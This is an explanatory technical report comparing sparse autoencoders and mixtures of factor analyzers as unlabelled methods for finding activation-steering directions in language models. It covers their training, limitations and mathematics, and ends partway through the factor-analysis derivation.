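# Finding steerable directions in language models without labels: mixtures of factor analyzers and sparse autoencoders compared

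## What is a steerable direction, and why look for one without labels?

A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. Along the way it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone running the model on their own machine can change before the computation finishes. Activation steering means changing them, usually by adding a fixed vector, to move the output towards or away from a concept such as baseball, flattery or French. A steerable direction is a vector that shifts the output in this way.

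Researchers usually find a steerable direction by choosing a concept, collecting text that shows it and text that does not, and comparing the activations. Two other methods start from the activations and don't require anyone to choose concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) is a probability model that covers the space of activations with Gaussian regions, each with its own few directions of variation. SAEs are the established tool. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) applied MFAs to language models in *From Directions to Regions*, as far as they know for the first time.

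### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on each token separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

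An activation holds only what the model has computed from the text up to that token. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model has the same vector at "bar" in both, because the words that show which meaning is intended come later. An activation can therefore contain less information than a reader of the whole sentence has.

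*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now common description of what happens between layers. Every token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token embedding and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. From here on, "activation" means this vector for one token at one layer.

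Steering depends on that additive design. When an experimenter adds a vector, it joins the sum just as a layer's own output does, and it stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The design also explains why a good vector takes work to find. Rotating the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would not change the model's behaviour. We therefore have no particular reason to expect any single coordinate of an activation to mean something, and any meaningful directions could point anywhere.

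### Concepts as directions

The assumption behind most of this work is the linear representation hypothesis: a model stores how strongly a concept is present as a distance along some direction in activation space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ

where f(x) is the activation for a text x, the number zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in that text, and aᵢ is that feature's representation vector. Some of the earliest evidence came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". Only the final step has to be linear. Working out whether a sentence is sarcastic may take any amount of tangled computation; the hypothesis concerns how the model writes down the answer.

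Models have use for more concepts than they have dimensions, and the superposition hypothesis offers an explanation of how they could represent them all. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) builds on the fact that a high-dimensional space has room for far more *almost* perpendicular directions than perpendicular ones. If a network uses these directions for features, the features interfere, since one active feature looks like slight activity in many others. This does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs. In their smallest demonstration, the researchers trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it began to store extra ones that overlapped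 somewhat. The researchers warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Garg and colleagues bounded the number of dimensions needed to represent m features when at most k are active at a time and a linear readout must recover each feature to within a fixed error. On the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and nearly that many are necessary. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions when k stays fixed. These bounds don't establish whether training produces such an arrangement.

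Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the hypothesis is a family of different claims, and they point to days of the week and months, which models can represent as circles. A circle takes two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it. This is compatible with linearity in a broad sense, but it is awkward for any method whose basic unit is a single vector. That difficulty is a large part of the motivation for trying MFAs.

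### Adding a vector, and four methods to compare against

In its simplest form, steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αw

where w is the steering vector and α sets the strength. If the linear representation hypothesis holds and w happens to equal aᵢ, the effect is easy to read off the sum above: zᵢ goes up by α and every other feature keeps its value. (An MFA's region centre is a location and has no natural reading as an arrow, so steering with one moves the activation part of the way towards it.) Too small an α does nothing visible. Too large an α damages the text, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found that stronger steering reduced instruction-following for every steering method they tried. Experimenters therefore try a range of strengths for each vector, 14 of them in AxBench and 15 in the MFA study.

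Results for SAEs and MFAs mean little without something to hold them against, and four comparators recur.

Prompting adds a request to the text instead of changing the activations directly. For AxBench, a second language model wrote the request for each concept. Shafran and colleagues used models that only continue text, so they put a sentence introducing the concept before the passage. Prompting needs the concept's name but no labelled examples, and it ranked first on AxBench.

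Difference in means (DiffMean or DiffMeans) averages the activations over text that shows the concept, subtracts the average over text that does not, and uses the difference as the steering direction. It needs labelled examples of both kinds of text. Both studies used 72 of each per concept, all machine-written.

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which also needs labelled examples. It learns a vector by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. Training uses the same vector to detect the concept, by taking its dot product with an activation, and to make responses that show the concept more probable, by adding the vector scaled by the strongest detections.

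LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, changes the model itself by training small low-rank corrections to its weight matrices. AxBench trained it on the positive examples alone. LoRA gives no direction to inspect, and serves as a baseline for ordinary finetuning.

Labels do not guarantee a clean vector. A difference in means picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of text, and superposition makes this contamination likely. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) built artificial activations with a known true direction and computed a signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared distance between the two means divided by the scatter within the two sets. The higher the ratio, the better the recovered vector tended to line up with the true one (rank correlation 0.91), so sets that overlap heavily may give a poor direction even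 when the labels are correct.

### What an unlabelled search offers

Every supervised method above requires naming the concept first. An unsupervised search finds concepts that nobody thought to label, and a single training run yields thousands of possible ones. Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with roughly 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each on 100 million activations. In this report, a *candidate* is anything an unsupervised method produces for possible use in steering: an SAE feature, the centroid (mean) of an MFA region, or an offset within a region.

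The number of directions that unsupervised methods find is the weaker of the two arguments for them. Wu and colleagues point out that supervised vectors take fewer resources to make and that one can add a new concept without retraining the rest, and they released supervised dictionaries for some 16,000 concepts. But they took those concepts from descriptions of SAE features, as did the MFA study for its difference-in-means baseline. In both studies, an unsupervised search supplied the concepts for the supervised methods to target, which illustrates how such a search can be useful.

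Many dictionaries could rebuild the same activations, but a theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a reason why a search without labels might still find the directions that the model uses. The theorem assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from some dictionary, and that the features occur in rich enough combinations. Under these assumptions, any other efficient dictionary needs at least twice as many features for some input. A dictionary is efficient if no alternative improves on its size or the length of its descriptions without doing worse on the other. This would distinguish the true dictionary from its efficient rivals, but real activations presumably meet the assumptions only roughly, and a training procedure can miss an optimum that exists.

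An unsupervised search finds candidate directions without labels, but turning one into a working control takes a good deal more effort. An SAE feature is a numbered vector with no name. Typically, a language model reads the passages that activate it most and writes a description, though Wu and colleagues complain that such descriptions lean towards individual tokens and miss higher-level abstractions. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, which brings human labels back in after the search. Someone then has to select a few candidates from thousands and test whether they have any effect.

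### Interpretable, detecting, output-changing

A candidate may have three properties that are easy to confuse. It is *interpretable* if a person can say briefly what it stands for. It *detects* a concept if a value computed from the activation rises when the text shows that concept. Steering requires the third property, which is that the candidate *changes the output*, meaning that intervening on it changes what the model writes in the predicted way.

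The best vector for detecting a concept can differ from the best vector for steering toward it. In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" is (1, 1). The vector (1, −1) detects "cat" without responding to "happy", because its dot product with "cat" is 1 and with "happy" is 0. But (1, −1) equals two times "cat" minus "happy", so steering with it adds twice the intended amount of "cat" and removes some "happy". The right vector to add is (1, 0), although as a detector it would also respond to happy texts.

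Garg and colleagues prove that this separation can be much greater, with detecting vectors and representation vectors arranged quite differently across a whole dictionary. Yao and colleagues illustrate the distinction by changing coordinates. If we multiply all activations by an invertible matrix A, a steering vector v must become Av, while a detector w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A, applied to w) to give the same readings. The two rules agree only when A is a rotation or reflection. People probably treat steering vectors and detectors as interchangeable because a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

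Evidence from trained SAEs supports this. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. They found that features rarely score high on both measures. When Wu and colleagues used labelled data to pick the SAE features that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks.

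Interpretability gets confused with the other two because a candidate is usually described from the passages that activate it, so the description tells us what the candidate detects. A clear label such as "references to baseball" is some evidence about what activates the candidate, but it is not yet evidence that amplifying the candidate will make a model talk about baseball.

### How experimenters score steered text

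Judging steered text by hand is slow, so a second language model usually does it. The model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 on separate scales. The concept score measures how well the text incorporates the target concept, and the fluency score measures how well it reads. AxBench adds an instruct score, which measures how well the text responds to the instruction in the prompt.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, which is the number of ratings divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A text with concept 2 and fluency 1 scores 2 / (1/2 + 1/1) = 1.33, a little below the ordinary average of 1.5. With three ratings of 2, 2 and 1, the score is 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. By convention, any zero makes the whole score zero, so a text with concept 2 and fluency 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average is 1. This suits steering, where the typical failure is a useless text that repeats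 the concept's name over and over.

The score depends on whether we take the harmonic mean before or after averaging across texts. For example, one steered text might have concept 2 and fluency 0, and another concept 0 and fluency 2. Each text has a harmonic mean of 0, so their average score is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1 for concept and 1 for fluency, and the harmonic mean of those is 1, even though neither text is good. Jørgensen and Hansen follow AxBench in scoring each text first.

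The number of ratings matters even more when comparing studies. Shafran and colleagues steer the model as it continues the words "I think that". There is no instruction to follow, so they rate only concept and fluency. A fluent text entirely about the concept scores 2. If the model had written the same text instead of answering an unrelated question, AxBench would have given it an instruct rating of 0 and an overall score of 0.

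## How does a sparse autoencoder search for directions?

If each activation is roughly a sum of a few feature vectors, it may be possible to work backwards from a large collection of activations to the vectors. An SAE is a small neural network trained to do this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used one to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Researchers have since changed many details but kept the basic steps.

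### From activations to a dictionary

Researchers run a large amount of ordinary text through the language model and record the activation at one layer for every token. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, and thought that more data made the features sharper. Typical activation length varies a lot between layers, so researchers usually rescale the activations to a standard average length. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, also threw out activations of extreme length, which often came from the first token of a text.

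The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Each number in z belongs to one SAE feature. The encoder computes it by taking the dot product of h with that feature's encoder vector (a row of the matrix W_enc), adding a bias and applying σ, which sets most of the results to zero. In the simplest SAEs, σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Papers usually call zᵢ the "activation" of feature i, but we call it the feature's *value* to distinguish it from the activation vector h. We call a feature active on a token if its value there is above zero.

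The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from these values:

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i. Apart from the constant b_dec, this is the formula for the linear representation hypothesis, with learned vectors in place of the unknown true ones. The number of features M is much larger than the number of dimensions. Most SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* have 16 features per dimension.

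Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, by gradient descent, to make the following loss small on average:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of z, since the values are never negative. Making every value tiny and every decoder vector correspondingly long would shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction. One way to prevent this is to fix the length of each decoder vector at 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each value in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

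This loss doesn't depend on the language model's output. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it let them use a feature's effect on the output as an independent check. But it also makes training favour vectors that are good for reconstructing activations, whether or not they are good for steering. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) gave a few of their SAEs a short extra round of training that also took the model's predictions into account.

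### Why sparsity prefers some directions

With more dictionary vectors than dimensions, many different sets of values can rebuild the same activation exactly. The sparsity penalty chooses between them.

In a two-dimensional space, a dictionary might contain three vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.707, 0.707). The first two vectors, each with a value of 2, reconstruct the activation (2, 2) perfectly with an L1 norm of 4. The diagonal alone, with a value of 2.83, also reconstructs it perfectly, but with an L1 norm of 2.83. Mixtures of the two have norms in between, so the L1 penalty is lowest for the diagonal alone. For the activation (2, 0), the code with the lowest L1 norm uses only (1, 0). Including the diagonal would require a negative value on (0, 1) to cancel its second coordinate, and the values can't be negative.

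In practice, the SAE also has to learn the dictionary. If activations like (2, 2) are common, it will tend to learn a diagonal vector. We want this if (2, 2) represents a concept of its own, but if it represents two unrelated concepts that often appear in the same text, the SAE has merged concepts that the language model keeps separate. McDougall and colleagues note that this has happened in toy models, and list whether real SAEs also do it as an open problem.

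### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty limits how many features are active, but it also shrinks the values of those that remain. If only the diagonal vector is active on (2, 2) and λ is 1, the loss is (2.83 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 2.33. The SAE therefore reconstructs (2, 2) as (1.65, 1.65), which has the right direction but is too short. The experimenter controls sparsity only indirectly, by trying different values of λ and counting the active features afterwards.

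TopK SAEs drop the penalty on the size of feature values. Instead, the encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. K directly controls how many features can be active on each token, and without the penalty, the remaining values don't shrink. The drawback is that K is the same for every token, even though some tokens presumably need more features than others.

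JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and set any value below it to zero, leaving values above it unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of active features (the L0 norm), so a feature with a value of 50 adds the same penalty as one with a value of 5. The number of active features can differ from token to token. McDougall and colleagues used a version of the penalty that grows with the squared distance from a target count, which lets the experimenter choose the average number of active features. Training is harder because a tiny change in a threshold usually changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active features, so ordinary gradient descent can't tune the thresholds. Researchers use an approximate gradient instead.

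McDougall and colleagues consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives at balancing sparsity against reconstruction. They also say there is no consensus on how to measure SAE quality.

### Open SAE suites

Most people who steer with SAEs use ones that others have trained. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope, from 2024, contained more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and several steering studies in this report used it. Llama Scope, also from 2024, covers Llama 3.1 8B. Both now have newer counterparts.

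Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December. It has JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The standard SAEs have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, with a target of 10 or 100 active per token. Four layers of each model also have wider SAEs for the residual stream, with up to a million features. The release includes SAEs for the chat models as well. McDougall and colleagues made these by training the original SAEs further on conversations.

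*Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026, with TopK SAEs for every layer of seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Each SAE allows 50 or 100 active features per token, from a dictionary of roughly 32,000 to 128,000. For six of the seven models, the Qwen Team trained the SAEs on the base model. Using them to steer the corresponding chat model assumes that the features also work there, which is better checked first.

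These suites fix at least one problem with the earlier work. About 65% of the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The Qwen Team added a small extra loss to prevent this and report a negligible number of dead features in almost all their SAEs.

### How a feature gets a description

A language model usually writes a feature's description by summarising the passages on which the feature's value is highest. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, shows these descriptions alongside the passages.

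Researchers can test a feature's description by using it to predict where the feature is active. McDougall and colleagues gave a language model the description and a shuffled list of passages, and asked it to pick out the passages on which the feature was active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a description fitted each passage, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They did this for four features chosen for their straightforward meanings, with about 1,000 examples each. The descriptions fitted very well where the feature's value was high and less well where it was low. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

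This tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Testing whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present is harder, because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. Templeton and colleagues could only do a basic check, and found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded strongly to the opening of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages.

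Writing new test cases can make a feature's description much more precise. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose, so the researchers concluded that it represents errors in code generally.

A plausible description is fairly weak evidence that the SAE has found something the language model uses. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still received plausible automatic descriptions. Those transformers had learned nothing, so the patterns must have come from the text or the architecture.

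### Steering with a feature

The simplest way to steer with feature i is to add its decoder vector, scaled by a strength α. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it. The Qwen Team used this method on a model that had inserted Chinese into an English answer. They ranked the features by their values on that answer, found one for Chinese near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered only in English.

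The other common method is clamping, which sets the feature to a chosen value c. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the version that Templeton and colleagues introduced. It starts by encoding the activation and recording the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ. It then replaces zᵢ with c, decodes the altered values, and adds e back. Everything except feature i cancels out, which leaves

h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

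Clamping is also a way of adding the decoder vector, with a strength that depends on the token. If c is 100, clamping adds 100 times the decoder vector at a token where the feature is inactive, and 70 times at a token where the feature already has a value of 30. The difference from adding a fixed multiple α matters most for suppression. Clamping to zero removes exactly what the feature contributed and leaves other tokens unchanged, whereas a fixed negative α pushes every token away from the concept, even where the feature was inactive.

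A reasonable value of c depends on the feature. Templeton and colleagues used multiples of each feature's highest value in their data. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 values between 100 and 575 and chose the best one for each feature.

Keeping the reconstruction error is important because SAEs leave out a good deal of the activation. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be in the error. Arad and colleagues give a formula that passes on the altered reconstruction without adding the error back. This formula changes the activation even when the steering strength is zero, so a loss of fluency could come from the missing error as well as from the feature.

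### Why the decoder vector?

Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, and either could in principle be added to the activation. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) say that the decoder vectors are the parts that make up the activation, and the encoder vectors are used to compute how much of each part is present. Steering means adding more of a part, so the decoder vector is the natural choice.

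The three-vector dictionary shows how different the encoder and decoder vectors can be. If the encoder used the decoder vectors, the activation (2, 2) would give dot products of 2, 2 and 2.83. With all three features active at these values, the SAE would rebuild (4, 4), twice the original activation. An encoder that works uses (1, −1) for the first feature, (−1, 1) for the second, and the diagonal with a threshold of 2 for the third. On (2, 2), it gives 0, 0 and 2.83. On (2, 0), the dot products are 2, −2 and 1.41, so only the first feature is active.

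The first feature now has the encoder vector (1, −1) and the decoder vector (1, 0), as in the "cat" and "happy" example. The −1 again helps with detection, but steering with the encoder vector would also remove some of another concept.

It is also a mistake to run a steering vector from another source, such as a difference in means, through the encoder to find out which features it contains. *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) gives two reasons why the result is misleading. A steering vector doesn't resemble the activations the SAE was trained on. It can also point away from some features, which an SAE can't represent because its feature activations are never negative.

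### Splitting

The features an SAE finds depend on its dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same one-layer model. The smallest SAE had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. The next had three and the largest had many more, a pattern that Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting.

Of the three base64 features in the middle SAE, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Splitting can therefore uncover real distinctions that nobody was looking for. The finer features also had more specific effects. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing made words like "denominator" more likely, while a narrower feature for "the" in machine learning writing did the same for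 "dataset" and "classifier".

Because features can split, an SAE may have no single feature for the concept we want to steer. A feature from a large dictionary may cover only part of the concept, and one from a small dictionary may be too broad. Makelov and colleagues also saw SAEs divide what seemed to be one concept into many features, including in toy models, so some splits may be artefacts of training. Features can also merge as the dictionary grows, so we can't simply arrange them in a tree and pick a level.

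### Absorption

Absorption occurs when a general feature stays inactive on some examples of its concept because a more specific feature represents the concept there instead. The sparsity penalty makes this more likely.

To see why, let the first coordinate of our two-dimensional space stand for "animal" and the second for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. A text about cats gives (2, 0) and a text about dogs gives (2, 2). We might hope for a dictionary with (1, 0) for "animal" and (0, 1) for "dog", both active on dogs. But a dictionary of (1, 0) and the unit vector along the diagonal also reconstructs both vectors, and it needs only one active feature for each. The L1 norm of its activations on dogs is 2.83 instead of 4, so it incurs a smaller penalty, even though its "animal" feature is inactive on dogs.

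The automatic description would probably still be "animals", because it is based only on passages where the feature is active. Adding the decoder vector (1, 0) would still steer towards animals. Suppression would partly fail, because clamping the "animal" feature to zero has no effect on a text about dogs. This argument gives a reason to expect absorption, but it doesn't establish how common absorption is in a particular SAE.

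Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild activations on its own, then a larger part, and so on up to the whole. This should help, because when a small set of early features includes "animal" but not "dog", the "animal" feature has to cover dogs too. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemma Scope* page that the technique helps "resolve flaws", but McDougall and colleagues list it as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs solve splitting.

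### Features that are active too often

In an SAE with 16,384 features and 100 active per token, the average feature is active on 0.6% of tokens, but some are active on more than 10%. It is hard to think of a specific concept that appears in so much ordinary text, and McDougall and colleagues found that more frequent features were slightly less interpretable. Penalties that count active features may contribute to the problem, since they don't discourage large values. McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on frequent features, and an aggressive version eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. Users of older SAE suites can filter out frequent features themselves.

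### Features that depend on the random seed

Training starts from random weights, and a different random seed can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The SAEs shared 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

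Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other SAEs. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but many features reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The 75% average is much higher than 30%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the model, the dictionary size and the part of the network are all different.

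Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing stable ones, both to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. They removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often. The unstable features' descriptions were also more superficial, with 39% mentioning substrings, compared with 11% for stable features. Training a second SAE and keeping the features that reappear would therefore remove many of the less useful candidates. Gemma Scope 2 includes versions of some SAEs trained with different seeds, so those can be checked without any training.

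Although individual unstable features change from run to run, together they span much the same subspace each time, so they are not just noise. Similarly, a pair of axes pointing north and east covers the same plane as a pair of diagonal axes. In GPT-2, the shared subspace has an effective dimension around 60% of the full space (compared with 80% for the stable features), so knowing it narrows the search only somewhat. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test steering, but if they are right about the geometry, an unstable feature is a somewhat arbitrary direction within a subspace that the data determine. A method that looks for subspaces might then describe that part of the activations better.

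## How does a mixture of factor analyzers search for regions and directions?

An MFA divides activation space into regions and learns a few directions for each one. An SAE has a single dictionary for the whole space, and any of its features can be active on any token. Hinton and two colleagues used an early version of the MFA to recognise handwritten digits, and *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (Ghahramani and Hinton, 1996) then gave an exact method for training MFAs.

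A mixture of factor analyzers groups similar data points (clustering) and describes each point with fewer numbers (dimensionality reduction) at the same time. Ghahramani and Hinton argue for combining the two because the directions that matter can differ from one cluster to the next, and how far apart two clusters seem can depend on those directions.

In the formulas below, x is an activation, and z no longer stands for the values of SAE features.

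### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains why measurements vary together. For example, students with good marks in physics tend to have good marks in chemistry and mathematics too, and a statistician might explain this with a single hidden factor. For language models, the measurements are the d coordinates of an activation, and the model is

x = Wz + ε

The vector z contains R numbers called factors, where R is much smaller than d. Each column of the matrix W is a loading, which lists how much each coordinate changes when one factor goes up by 1. The last term, ε, is noise that affects each coordinate independently.

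The model assumes that the factors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise is also normal, with mean 0 and covariance matrix Ψ. This matrix is diagonal: it has the noise variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. (This version also assumes that the average activation is zero, which we can arrange by subtracting it first.)

We can now work out the covariance of x. The factors have the identity matrix as their covariance, so Wz has covariance WWᵀ. The noise is independent of the factors, so its covariance simply adds on:

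C = WWᵀ + Ψ

Because Ψ is zero off the diagonal, WWᵀ has to account for any tendency of two coordinates to rise and fall together.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which the data vary most. Suppose the first two coordinates of an activation rise and fall together, each with a variance of about 1, while the third varies on its own with a variance of 25. The first principal component is the third coordinate. Factor analysis with one factor would instead give the loading (1, 1, 0) and assign the third coordinate's variance to Ψ. Ghahramani and Hinton make this point when they say that PCA is not robust to independent noise.

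They also object that PCA doesn't define a proper probability density, because it treats a point far out along the principal directions as no less likely than a point near the middle. This is a problem for a mixture, which has to compare how probable an activation is under each region. Tipping and Bishop, in *Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, fixed this by deriving PCA from a model closely related to factor analysis. The main difference is that their model has the same noise variance in every direction.

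The diagonal Ψ is a slightly odd choice for a language model because it gives each coordinate its own noise variance. We could rotate the residual stream, and the matrices that use it, without changing the language model's behaviour, but factor analysis might then find different factors. Probabilistic PCA doesn't have this problem. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice.

### From one analyzer to many

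A single factor analysis describes all the activations as one stretched cloud, and it can't have more factors than there are dimensions. A mixture of factor analyzers has K clouds, which we call components or regions. Component k has its own centroid μ_k and its own loadings W_k. According to the model, an activation arises in three steps. First, chance picks a component, with probability π_k for component k. Next, the factors z_k take random values, which determine a position within the region. Finally, noise shifts each coordinate a little. The result is

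x = μ_k + W_k z_k + ε

Within component k, activations therefore have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_k and covariance C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ. Adding up the components gives the density for the whole space:

p(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, C₁) + π₂N(x | μ₂, C₂) + … + π_K N(x | μ_K, C_K)

Here N(x | μ, C) is the Gaussian density:

N(x | μ, C) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)) / √((2π)ᵈ det C)

The expression in the exponent is a squared distance from the centroid, adjusted for the region's shape, so a step in a direction where the region is wide counts for less than an equal step where it is narrow. The determinant in the denominator measures how much space the region covers. A larger region spreads the same total probability more thinly.

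Ghahramani and Hinton use the same Ψ for all components, as do Shafran and colleagues. This makes sense if Ψ represents measurement noise, which should be the same everywhere. Each component can instead have its own Ψ.

The loadings make the model much smaller than an ordinary mixture of Gaussians. An unrestricted covariance matrix in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so each region would need 8.4 million numbers, and 32,000 regions would need 268 billion, compared with 8 billion parameters in the language model itself. With ten loadings, each region needs 40,960 numbers to describe its shape, and 32,000 regions need 1.3 billion.

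The formula for the density contains C⁻¹, and inverting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for every region would be very slow. A standard identity avoids this:

C⁻¹ = Ψ⁻¹ − Ψ⁻¹W(I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹WᵀΨ⁻¹

Inverting Ψ only requires taking the reciprocal of each diagonal entry. The other matrix to invert is R × R, which is 10 × 10 when there are ten loadings. *Large-scale gradient-based training of Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (Gepperth, 2023) uses a similar identity for the determinant.

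### Which region does an activation belong to?

The responsibility of component k for an activation x is the probability that x came from that component. Bayes' theorem gives

r_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / p(x)

The responsibilities of all the components add up to 1.

Suppose a mixture in two-dimensional space has two components with equal weights, and Ψ is the identity matrix. The first component has its centroid at (0, 0) and the single loading (2, 0), so its variance is 5 horizontally and 1 vertically. The second has its centroid at (4, 2) and the single loading (0, 2), so its variance is 1 horizontally and 5 vertically.

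Now take the activation x = (2.5, 0.5). It is 2.55 away from the first centroid and 2.12 away from the second, so a method that goes by plain distance would assign it to the second region. The MFA divides each squared displacement by the variance in that direction:

- component 1: 2.5²/5 + 0.5²/1 = 1.5
- component 2: 1.5²/1 + 1.5²/5 = 2.7

The weights and determinants are the same for both components, so they cancel, and

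r₁(x) = e^(−0.75) / (e^(−0.75) + e^(−1.35)) ≈ 0.65

The activation is more likely to belong to the first region, even though the second centroid is nearer. It is 2.5 to the right of the first centroid, but that region is wide horizontally, so this is only about 1.1 standard deviations. It is 1.5 to the left of the second centroid, which is 1.5 standard deviations because that region is narrow horizontally.

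The weights can reverse the result. If 80% of all activations came from the second component, r₁ would fall to 0.31.

A region can have a responsibility near 1 for a point it fits badly. The point (20, −20) is far from both regions, but the second component's responsibility for it is almost 1 because the first fits even worse. Shafran and colleagues describe this as a key limitation of MFAs. An activation unlike anything in the training text is still assigned to some region, even when none of them describes it well. The density p(x) is more useful for spotting such points, since it is extremely low for them. Gepperth used MFAs to detect outliers among images.

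### Where in the region is it?

Once we have a component, we can estimate the factors for a particular activation. The usual estimate is their average value given x, known as the posterior mean:

ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ_k)

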